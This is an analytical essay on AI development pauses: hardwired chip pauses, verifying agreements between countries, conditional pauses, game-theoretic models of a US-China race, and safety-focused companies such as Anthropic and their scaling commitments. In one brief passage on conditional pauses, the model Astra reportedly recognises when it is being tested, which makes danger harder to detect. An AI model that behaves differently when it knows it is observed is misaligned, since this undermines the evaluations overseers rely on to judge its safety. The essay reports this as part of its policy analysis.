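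In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can run existing models efficiently but lack operations needed for training. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, which members of the group wrote, governments would phase out the older chips once factories were making enough of the new ones. Companies could go on selling AI services, so customers would lose much less than under Gan's learn-then-replay, in which they get nothing for two and a half years.

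People can still find better training methods during a hardwired pause. The group says the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Someone who expects algorithms to improve rapidly should therefore still expect an overhang, though a smaller one than if chips were also accumulating.

### Whether each side can check the other

Gan's company faces a deadline but no competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country whose AI is six months behind. Copying from the leader accounts for 81% of this follower's early progress. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the leader can pause alone for 12 months, rather than six, before the follower catches up.

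If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe (a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI in either country) is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both countries lowers it to 27%. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a 24-month joint pause lowers the probability to about 7%.

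These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country develops AI that surpasses human experts, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect everyone. Gan also calculates the risk if the slower country's development stays dangerous until it is complete.

| Policy | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Risk if the other country's development runs to completion |
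|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The risk in the second column is high under every policy, including the joint pause. In Gan's model the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, so the follower is still dangerous after the pause ends. Sharing safety research would help a lot. If the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, the leader's 12-month pause would leave a risk of 62% in this column instead of 94%. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety discoveries on top of its own, the risk would be 47%.

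A joint pause also works only if both countries resist the temptation to cheat. Both go on acquiring chips while they pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and needs less time to catch up. The follower would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the programme and restart its own, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

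Inspectors can make up for the lost time by looking harder, but each country will pay for inspections only up to what it gains from the agreement. With the payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose for illustration, the agreement can hold until month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, it can hold until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't hold even at the start. The agreement is also harder to sustain between countries that are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail from the start unless inspections were cheaper.

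Gan bases his payoffs on lower risks than those in his simulations. When he uses the simulated risks, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a race carries an 80% risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after safety research has lowered that risk.

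In the illustrative version, about a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time is enough to deter a calculating government from cheating, because a country that is caught loses so much. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, so protecting against a reckless rival would take far more inspections.

Gan's clock runs because computing power keeps growing. A hardwired pause would slow it, and might stop it once governments had phased out the old training chips. Its proponents also think that cheating would be hard to hide, because training a model far beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheat would have to pass these chips off as serving customers. They argue that the chip supply is also easy to control, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips,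 and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm.

Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government in 2024, is less confident. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the United States doesn't yet have technology that could confidently verify that China had stopped. His view is compatible with the argument about chip factories. Inspectors can watch a few suppliers with fairly simple methods, but many training chips already exist, and until they are gone someone has to check how their owners use them. The early years of a hardwired pause would therefore depend on the technology that Harris thinks is missing.

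### Whether a pause would ever end

Some people fear a pause because they think it would be permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress comes only from steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. He says the rapid progress of recent years disappears after adjusting for companies' increased spending. If a pause broke the momentum, he argues, it would scare off investors, who would be hard to win back. He thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction.

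Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart AI development for an extremely long time after a pause. She compares those who fear this to a man on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people probably won't forget about it.

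A pause on AI seems less likely to become permanent than the bans on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes, which governments may never lift. Far more people want to use AI than want to clone themselves, and their daily use of existing AI services would remind them of what more advanced systems might do. Wolajacy's argument also supports a long delay more than a permanent halt. He accepts that chips would keep improving, so training a given model would become cheaper, and developers would eventually need much less money from nervous investors.

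This objection is hard to combine with the worry about an overhang. If investment collapses, companies will buy few chips and have no large stockpile when they restart. If chips pile up, somebody has kept investing, and AI development is unlikely to have ended. An opponent of a pause can worry about both, but shouldn't give both full weight.

The default risk affects how much the chance of a permanent pause matters, but not whether a pause raises or lowers the risk. The following figures assume that never building powerful AI would be as bad as extinction, which is an extreme view, and they leave out any harm from temporary delay. If the default risk is 75% and a 12-month pause would cut it to 37%, the pause is worthwhile unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above 60%. If the default risk is 5% and the pause would cut it to 1.7%, a 3.4% chance of a permanent pause is enough to cancel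 the benefit. Someone who thinks a world without powerful AI would be fairly good could accept a much higher chance of a permanent pause in both cases.

### Harm from enforcement

A pause needs enforcement, which can do harm of its own, and the danger grows as training takes fewer chips. If a forbidden project needs 300,000 chips today and training becomes three times as efficient every year, it would need about 1,200 chips in five years and five chips in ten. Inspectors who began by visiting a few giant data centres would eventually have to watch ordinary businesses and homes.

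Some opponents of an indefinite pause conclude that it would require a global police state. Supporters reply that governments could also ban research on better chips and training methods, which would slow the fall in the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Banning research is a serious restriction, but laboratories and chip factories are easier to supervise than everybody who owns a computer. The hardwired pause avoids part of the problem by limiting what new chips can do.

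A pause would also give governments more power over AI. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a supporter of pausing answers this objection by saying that committees can do good work if they have a serious task. This addresses the fear that officials would be incompetent, but not the fear that they would use a monopoly on advanced AI to make themselves impossible to remove. Addressing that fear requires something else, such as limits on what officials may do with the systems they control.

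Enforcing a pause could also lead to war. When Shapira asked Harris whether the United States should have bombs ready in case some data centres went rogue, Harris answered that certain things don't have to be said. Plan A openly threatens to destroy chips, and that threat could turn a false alarm about cheating into an attack.

As with a permanent pause, at a default risk of 75%, a pause that cuts the risk to 37% is still worthwhile if enforcing it brings a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction. At a default risk of 5%, a pause with the same enforcement risk is far worse than carrying on. The dangers of surveillance and war that come with enforcement don't shrink if AI is safer than people feared, so people with low estimates of the default risk have good reason to insist on mild enforcement. They could consistently support controls on ASML's machines and oppose a treaty that relies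 on air strikes.

### Pausing now, at a warning sign or by treaty

Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible. A pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The two governments could then negotiate a long slowdown, such as Plan A, or an indefinite halt, such as Plan S. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China by other means. He disagrees with Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's impression is that Amodei thinks domestic measures could make the risk very small.

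Gan's agreement paper gives some support to the first stage of Lifland's plan, since the leader can stop for up to 12 months without being overtaken. But a leader that pauses for all 12 months has no lead left, so the negotiators would have to finish well before then, and treaties between rival powers have usually taken years.

Lifland's proposal differs from what Scott Alexander calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander uses the label for people who want a company or country to stop but have no plan for what happens if others keep racing. According to Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it is unlikely, and thinks unilateral stops would ruin the chances of managing a race safely. Mowshowitz replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.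 Alexander's objection has less force against Lifland, who has a plan in case others keep racing.

A conditional pause would start only when AI systems reach a stated level of danger. Its supporters argue that researchers would then have stronger models to study, and that clearer evidence of danger would persuade governments to pause for longer. They also expect more people to support a ban on building very dangerous systems than a ban on building any new ones. Companies wouldn't have to give up anything they are already doing.

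Gan's first model compares pausing early with pausing late. If safety research is equally productive throughout and knowledge keeps its value, a 12-month pause works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The case for waiting is strongest if stronger models make research three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge becomes useless. The best pause then starts after 9.2 months, but the risk is still 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Pausing too late is much worse than pausing too early. After about month 16, an extra month of pause at the usual level of safety research raises the risk, because existing systems are already very dangerous and little future hazard is left to remove.

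This is a serious problem for conditional pauses, because three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months and nobody will know when those months have begun. If a test detects the danger a few weeks late, the pause might lose most of its benefit. Astra's ability to recognise tests makes late detection more likely. A cautious trigger would help. For instance, the pause could start when a system passes only a fraction of the tests for dangerous abilities, and the developer would then have to prove that going further is safe.

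A company that sets its own trigger for pausing may ignore it. Rodriguez reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's commitments are not empty, since it had accepted the expense of pausing its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security. But since 2025 its safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor is most likely to do that when the race is close, which is also when a pause would be most useful.

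Even a trigger that works perfectly can raise the overall risk if only one country obeys it. In Gan's two-country model, the leader adopts a monthly ceiling on risk and slows down just enough to stay under it. The leader's own risk falls from 75% to 65%. But the ceiling slows the leader near the end, when its systems are most powerful, which gives the follower time to catch up. The world then has two countries with extremely dangerous systems, and the overall risk rises from 80% to 97%. A pause at the start doesn't have this effect, because neither country's systems are very dangerous yet.

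A treaty avoids that problem if both countries comply, but it may also come late. Harris thinks a formal treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects action only after a disaster, such as an AI incident that cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. In that case, Trump would deal with Xi directly, and the United States would need verification tools it doesn't have. Harris therefore wants to develop them now, which is sensible for anyone who expects a pause to come late.

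A pause after such a disaster would start with dangerous systems already in use, and in Gan's model a pause at that point raises the risk. But the pause in his model freezes development and leaves the most advanced systems running. Governments could also withdraw those systems and go back to older ones, which would lower the state hazard during the pause and make a late halt much more useful.

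## Misalignment risk against the risk that a rival gets there first

Ben preferred racing to pausing alone because he expected a lone pause to let less careful developers build the first dangerous systems and a rival country end up ahead. Most arguments that the United States must stay ahead of China are based on the same two worries.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing most fully in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give the first country that had it a decisive military advantage, and he feared that a dictatorship armed with it might last forever. He doubted that a treaty would hold, because a country that cheated could leave the others permanently behind within months. He also accepted that misalignment was a serious danger, and used it as an argument for racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum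 and Dung, 2026) recounts that he wanted the United States to build a lead large enough that it could "cash in" part of it on extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. A country with a rival close behind wouldn't have that time to spare. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

### One formula for both dangers

Suppose that two countries are trying to build superintelligence. Let u be the chance that the rival builds it first, m the chance that the home country's system causes a catastrophe if the home country is first, and m′ the same chance for the rival's system. As before, L is the share of value lost if the rival succeeds safely, and catastrophe is worth 0. If a safe success by the home country is worth 1, then

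$$\text{value} = (1-u)(1-m) + u(1-m')(1-L)$$

The first term covers futures where the home country builds superintelligence first, and the second covers futures where the rival does. Unlike the formula used to score Anna's, Ben's and Clara's policies, this one separates the two countries' risks and leaves out the losses from delay. The following numbers are invented.

| | u | m | m′ | Total risk of catastrophe | Value |
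|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country races | 0.2 | 20% | 30% | 22% | 0.78 − 0.14L |
| Home country slows down alone | 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.80 − 0.35L |
| Both countries slow down | 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 12% | 0.88 − 0.16L |

If only the home country slows down, its own risk halves, but the total risk falls by only 2 points because the more dangerous rival becomes much more likely to build first. Racing is better than slowing down alone once L exceeds about 9.5%. Someone who thinks a future led by the rival would be 95% as good as one led by the home country (L = 5%) should therefore favor slowing down, and someone who thinks it would be 85% as good (L = 15%) should favor racing, even though they agree about every risk in the table. If the rival slows down too, slowing down is better than racing at every L from 0 to 100%.

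A government may have to decide before it knows whether its rival would slow down too. If L is 30%, slowing down is the better bet when the chance that the rival follows is above 31%. That threshold rises to 49% if L is 50%, and to 70% if a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction.

The rival's carelessness matters separately from how it would use its power. If m′ were above about 37% in the first two rows, racing would carry less total risk, so even someone who didn't care which country won should race. If m′ were 20%, racing would be better only when L exceeded 21%. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety, which could lower m′. They think this research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, since it would make whichever country got there first more likely to know how to align its system.

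Lower risks favour racing. If all three risks in the first two rows were a tenth as large, racing would be better once L exceeded 0.7%. If they were twice as large, L would have to exceed 33%. So someone who puts the home country's risk at 40% can still consistently support a race if they think a rival's victory would destroy more than a third of the future's value.

Few people who argue about the race say what they think L is, and it is hard to estimate impartially. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a writer who is not American asks whether preferring the United States to the Chinese Communist Party just comes from having American friends and a similar culture. A Chinese official would presumably worry about an American victory instead.

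Racing advocates may also overstate L by comparing a rival's victory with an ideal future. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Suppose this danger reduces the value of a safe American victory to 75% of the best future, while a safe Chinese victory would be worth 70%. The loss from a Chinese victory is then 5/75, or about 7%, and slowing down unilaterally is slightly better than racing in the example.

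### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt in Carlsmith's example, each side does best by holding back if the other does too. A treaty has to punish cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a trust dilemma it mainly has to reassure each side that the other is complying.

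Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Competing teams choose how many precautions to take, and precautions slow them down. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Teams cut corners most when they are nearly level and when losing would be very bad. Adding teams also makes disaster more likely, and so can letting them know too much about each other's progress. The model's "enmity", meaning how much each team would hate to see another win, is the same quantity as L. At maximum enmity, a team regards a rival's safe success as no better than disaster.

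In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race between countries is a trust dilemma. Governments that believe superintelligence brings decisive power have a reason to race for it. But in Katzke and Futerman's view, the same belief makes the race extremely dangerous, because it gives the rival a reason to attack before the leader finishes and makes losing control of the system much worse. A government that understood this would prefer mutual restraint. However, their argument applies only to governments that take loss of control seriously. One that believes in decisive power but dismisses misalignment could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

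One commentator claimed in 2026 that an agreement could work only if the probability of catastrophe were well above 50%. He argued that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each can deter the other. Building a superintelligence, in his view, is the same act as using it, so a country that kept the agreement could not retaliate against one that broke it.

Suppose the rival has promised not to build superintelligence and will keep its word. Let N be the value of the present world on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and victory is 1. If the home country breaks the agreement, it wins with probability 1 − m, where m is the misalignment risk, so cheating is better than complying only if m is less than 1 − N. The 50% threshold therefore applies only to someone who thinks the present world is halfway in value between extinction and victory. If the present world is 90% as good as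 victory, cheating is no longer better once the risk reaches 10%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because the rival isn't racing.

The commentator's worry about secret projects still matters, because the home country can't be certain the rival will keep its word. Suppose N is 0.9, L is 50%, the risk is 20% whoever builds, and each country has an even chance of being first if both build. The home country should keep the agreement only if it is at least two-thirds sure the rival is doing the same. If the risk were 40%, the home country would need to be only one-third sure. The higher the risk, the less reassurance a treaty has to provide, and there is no particular level of risk at which agreement suddenly becomes possible.

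Gan's model of agreements, used in the previous section to show how inspections become harder over time, assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for controlling the outcome, so a country that survives without control loses 80% of the total value (L = 80%). He puts the risk at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. By his formulas, if control were worth less than twice as much as survival (L below two-thirds), each country would do better to pause whatever the other did, even without inspections. Cheating is tempting in the model because of the values he chose for survival and control, and he acknowledges that no evidence guides that choice.

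### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. It considers two states that each decide to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no risk but gives a racing rival an advantage. One of the states still builds superintelligence eventually, so a pause here means slower and safer development.

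In their model a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and catastrophe −C. Moving from victory to defeat loses W, and moving from victory to catastrophe loses 1 + C, so L is W/(1 + C). Depending on the values, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

- Safe Harmony: both pause, because each fears catastrophe more than defeat.
- Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't.
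- Preemption: both race.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The table converts their thresholds into values of L, for their case in which the states are fairly sure how to build superintelligence.

| Leader's chance of winning if both race or both pause | Safe Harmony | Trust | Subversion | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | L below 10% | 10% to 39% | Never | Above 39% |
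| 73% | L below 19% | 19% to 26% | Never | Above 26% |
| 95% | L below 20% | Never | Above 20% | Never |

In an even race, both states prefer mutual restraint if L is below 39%, but if L is 10% or higher, they also have to trust each other. A leader with a 95% chance of winning can pause at any value of L. But its lead makes the laggard harder to restrain, because cutting corners is the laggard's only real chance of winning. By this reasoning, if America raced further ahead to negotiate from strength, China would have more reason to refuse mutual restraint.

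Two states can move from Preemption to Trust if they come to fear catastrophe more or if the winner gains less power over the loser, since both changes lower L. Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also helps, because it makes a state less likely to win by cutting corners. Doubling this uncertainty raises the limit for mutual restraint in an even race from 39% to 57%. Restraint also becomes more attractive when racing is more dangerous, and the limit would be 63% if racing carried a 30% risk instead of 15%.

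These limits probably favor a moratorium too much, because Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes all the risk. They also end the game when one state succeeds, so a laggard that keeps developing AI afterwards adds no danger in their model. The previous section showed how much that assumption can matter.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards Trust because they increasingly fear losing control of AI. As evidence they cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the national safety institutes that followed. Almost all of this happened in 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has since said it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about alignment. Official attitudes can evidently shift in either direction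 within a year or two.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the same 18 months of dangerous development that Gan's other papers study. Their incentives are similar to those of rival countries, because each company gains by finishing earlier and bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

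According to Gan, if one rule binds all three companies, they will accept a month's delay that removes at least 0.0025 of hazard, which equals the monthly discount rate. A racing company requires 0.083, or 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the hazard it causes and because a month's delay also lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize for leading the market.

He runs the model with a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed and again with 25%. In both cases he sets the strength of the competition so that racing companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable.

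| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap explained by the prize, if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| Share explained by the prize, if he removes it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger is more willing to take risks for the prize. On average, the prize explains more of the gap at 75%, while the companies' disregard for each other's share of the danger explains more at 25%.

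If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition makes the companies choose to put exactly half their computing power into capabilities. At a risk of 10%, a month's delay at that pace removes only 0.0063 of hazard. Three companies with no prize to compete for would still refuse a delay that removed less than 0.0075, because they are impatient and each counts only a third of the hazard. They would therefore go faster than the pace Gan imposes, and a prize could only speed them up further. The 11.8% threshold marks where his calibration stops working, and doesn't mean that racing is safe or wise below that risk, or that competition stops rewarding speed there. But it suggests that someone who puts the risk at 5% should expect fast development even without rivals.

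Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that the heads of six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company still has the same reason to hurry. If the accord led every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the companies would also race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

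### Whether the premises hold for the United States and China

In the example, slowing down raises the rival's chance of being first from 0.2 to 0.5. If it raised that chance only to 0.3, racing would be better only when L exceeded 86%. The choice therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap between the countries.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power and that this advantage is growing. If that is right and the two countries use their chips equally well, the United States could cut its capabilities research to a tenth of its normal level and still match Chinese research at full speed. China could also copy American discoveries, but copying can't put it ahead of the United States.

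Gan's model of two countries leads to the same conclusion with a wider gap in research speed. A leader that put 0.86% of its computing power into capabilities, instead of 50%, would never lose its lead. It could stretch 18 months of development to almost four years and still finish first. But its margin would keep shrinking, leaving it less able to respond to a surprise. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, the leader could hardly slow down. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and a gap of a few months between the best models wouldn't be enough to tell which case is closer to reality.

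It is much harder to say whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain decisive power. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence, leaving the rival unable to deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart these methods. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, America's nuclear monopoly was brief but lasted long enough to win the Second World War.

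In Gan's model, if the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly carries on, the follower overtakes it during the pause but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts and still finishes first, after 39.6 months. Cheating would therefore gain the follower nothing unless it could use its temporary lead to force concessions, sabotage the leader's programme or win a war.

Someone who doubts that victory would be decisive may still favor racing. According to *China won't win the AI race*, a gradual economic and military advantage can look like even more of a reason to race, and many officials and investors expect that kind of advantage. People who see AI as an ordinary but important industry tend to have a low L, but they also have a low m, and in the example a small m makes racing better even when L is 1%. According to the same source, racing is justified at most when coordination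 is impossible, and is deeply regrettable even then.

If victory would be decisive, the race itself could cause a war. Rendall and colleagues think neither government is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres at present, partly because officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. The formula leaves out these risks. With L at 30%, racing scores 0.738 and slowing down alone 0.695, so an extra 6% chance of a war as bad as extinction would cancel racing's advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the related point that racing might leave the United States ahead of China and still leave both worse off than if neither had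 raced.

The evidence about China's response is mixed. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and find that China, at least in public, isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a race. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

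Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. A visitor to Beijing in 2024, quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, found quiet confidence that China would get the computing power it needed, and described national plans for data centres and domestic chips. These plans show that China wants to keep up, but not that it would press ahead if the United States stopped. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

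A blogger's simulation shows how much the case for racing depends on China's assumed response. The blogger put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% if the United States won a race, 20% if China won it, and 15% if China built advanced AI without a race. Racing scored slightly higher than holding back, 0.754 to 0.722, on a scale where a careful international project is worth 1. But the simulation assumed that China would certainly build first if the United States held back, and a commenter objected that China might slow down as well. Even on the blogger's assumptions, trying to set up the international project was better than racing if the attempt had at least roughly a 12% chance of success.

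Gan's model of companies gives a reason to expect that if one competitor slows, its rivals will slow somewhat too. With only two competitors, his condition implies that when one slows a little, so does the other, because speed brings less advantage in a less urgent race. With three companies, if one slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others cut their capabilities research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, only about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. A government that saw a chance to overtake its rival might not behave like these companies, because each company in the model chooses a single pace and keeps to it.

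After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents and what it calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither limits how fast anyone develops AI, so they don't directly change the risk of a race. But in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, each government will hold back if it is confident enough that the other is doing the same, and regular contact between officials is one of the few ways to build that confidence before any inspectors are in place.

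## Safety-focused companies that build at the frontier

Some AI founders make an argument similar to the case for racing a rival country. They think AI may well cause a catastrophe, and say they should build it themselves because they expect somebody more careless to build it otherwise. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei puts the risk at 10% to 25%, makes this argument most openly. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and weren't confident that it would go well. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes the plan as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argues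 that by building carefully, "we could reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would have been without Anthropic.

The argument has four premises:

- Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not the careful company does.
- Having a careful developer among the leaders makes catastrophe less likely.
- Working at the frontier gives the company advanced models to study, and influence over rivals and lawmakers.
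- The company doesn't speed up the race so much that the extra danger outweighs these benefits.

A high default risk gives a careful company more danger to remove, but none of the four premises follows from it.

Others had reasoned this way before Anthropic existed. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who puts the probability of catastrophe at about 20%, signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause in March 2023, the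 same month he registered his own AI company, xAI. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all acted partly out of distrust of an existing company, and each new company added a competitor.

### What a careful company adds to the race

Suppose the leading developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company whose own risk is 10% enters the field and has a 30% chance of taking the lead. The new competition makes the other developers hurry, which raises their risk to 25%. The total risk is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 25%, or 20.5%, so the careful company has slightly increased the risk. If the others' risk rises only to 22%, the total falls to 18.4%. The company reduces the total risk as long as the others' risk stays below about 24.3%.

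The table shows the total risk for other values, again with a 30% chance that the careful company takes the lead. If the total is below 20%, building at the frontier is safer than staying out.

| Careful company's own risk | Others' risk 18% | Others' risk 20% | Others' risk 22% | Others' risk 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6% | 17.0% | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| 15% | 17.1% | 18.5% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
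| 20% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 23.5% |

Competition may make the careful company less careful too. If its own risk rises to 15% while the others' rises to 22%, nearly all the benefit disappears. If a founder wrongly believes her company is more careful than the others, and its risk is really 20%, she does harm unless it makes the others safer.

Each percentage point added to the others' risk raises the total by 0.7 points, while each point taken off the careful company's own risk lowers it by only 0.3. A founder who expects to lead less than half the time should therefore worry more about how she affects her rivals' risk than about her own company's. The first column describes a company that makes its rivals safer, for instance by publishing methods that they adopt, and so would reduce the total risk even if it never took the lead.

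These figures assume that the others would carry on regardless. Suppose instead that the careful company's staying out would leave some chance of a treaty that cut the risk to 8%, as Anna's did, and that entering would destroy this chance. If entry brings the total down to 18.4%, staying out would be better if the chance of the treaty were above about 13%. But entering could make a treaty more likely, because governments listen to people who run large AI companies. If entry raises the total to 20.5%, a 4% chance of winning such a treaty would cancel the harm. So for someone who thinks treaties are possible, a company's influence on governments can matter more than how carefully it trains its models.

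A company can also raise the risk by entering and still lower it by staying. If its arrival has pushed the others' risk to 25% and its departure wouldn't slow them, leaving would raise the total risk from 20.5% to 25%. Leaving would help only if the others slowed enough to bring their risk below 20.5%. An employee can therefore consistently think that Anthropic's founding was a mistake and keep working there. But a company with competitors can use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything, so a lot depends on whether it can commit itself to stopping.

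### Promises to stop

Anthropic once made such a commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This was a conditional pause in the terms used here, although Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

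Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a published roadmap for improving safeguards, regular risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's July 2026 revision keeps the appendix. Amodei says that the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a few months isn't a significant lead, Anthropic will seldom have one.

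Restricting the promise this way makes sense if the company exists to keep careless developers out of the lead. In the case above, the total risk is 18.4%. If pausing halves the careful company's own risk to 5% but cuts its chance of leading from 30% to 10%, the total rises to 20.3%. If the company's lead is big enough that it can pause without reducing its chance of leading, the total falls to 16.9%. Without such a lead, pausing still lowers the total if rivals respond by slowing down enough to cut their risk from 22% to below about 19.9%. Gan's model of three companies suggests that rivals do slow down somewhat when one of them does, but Anthropic evidently didn't want to depend on that.

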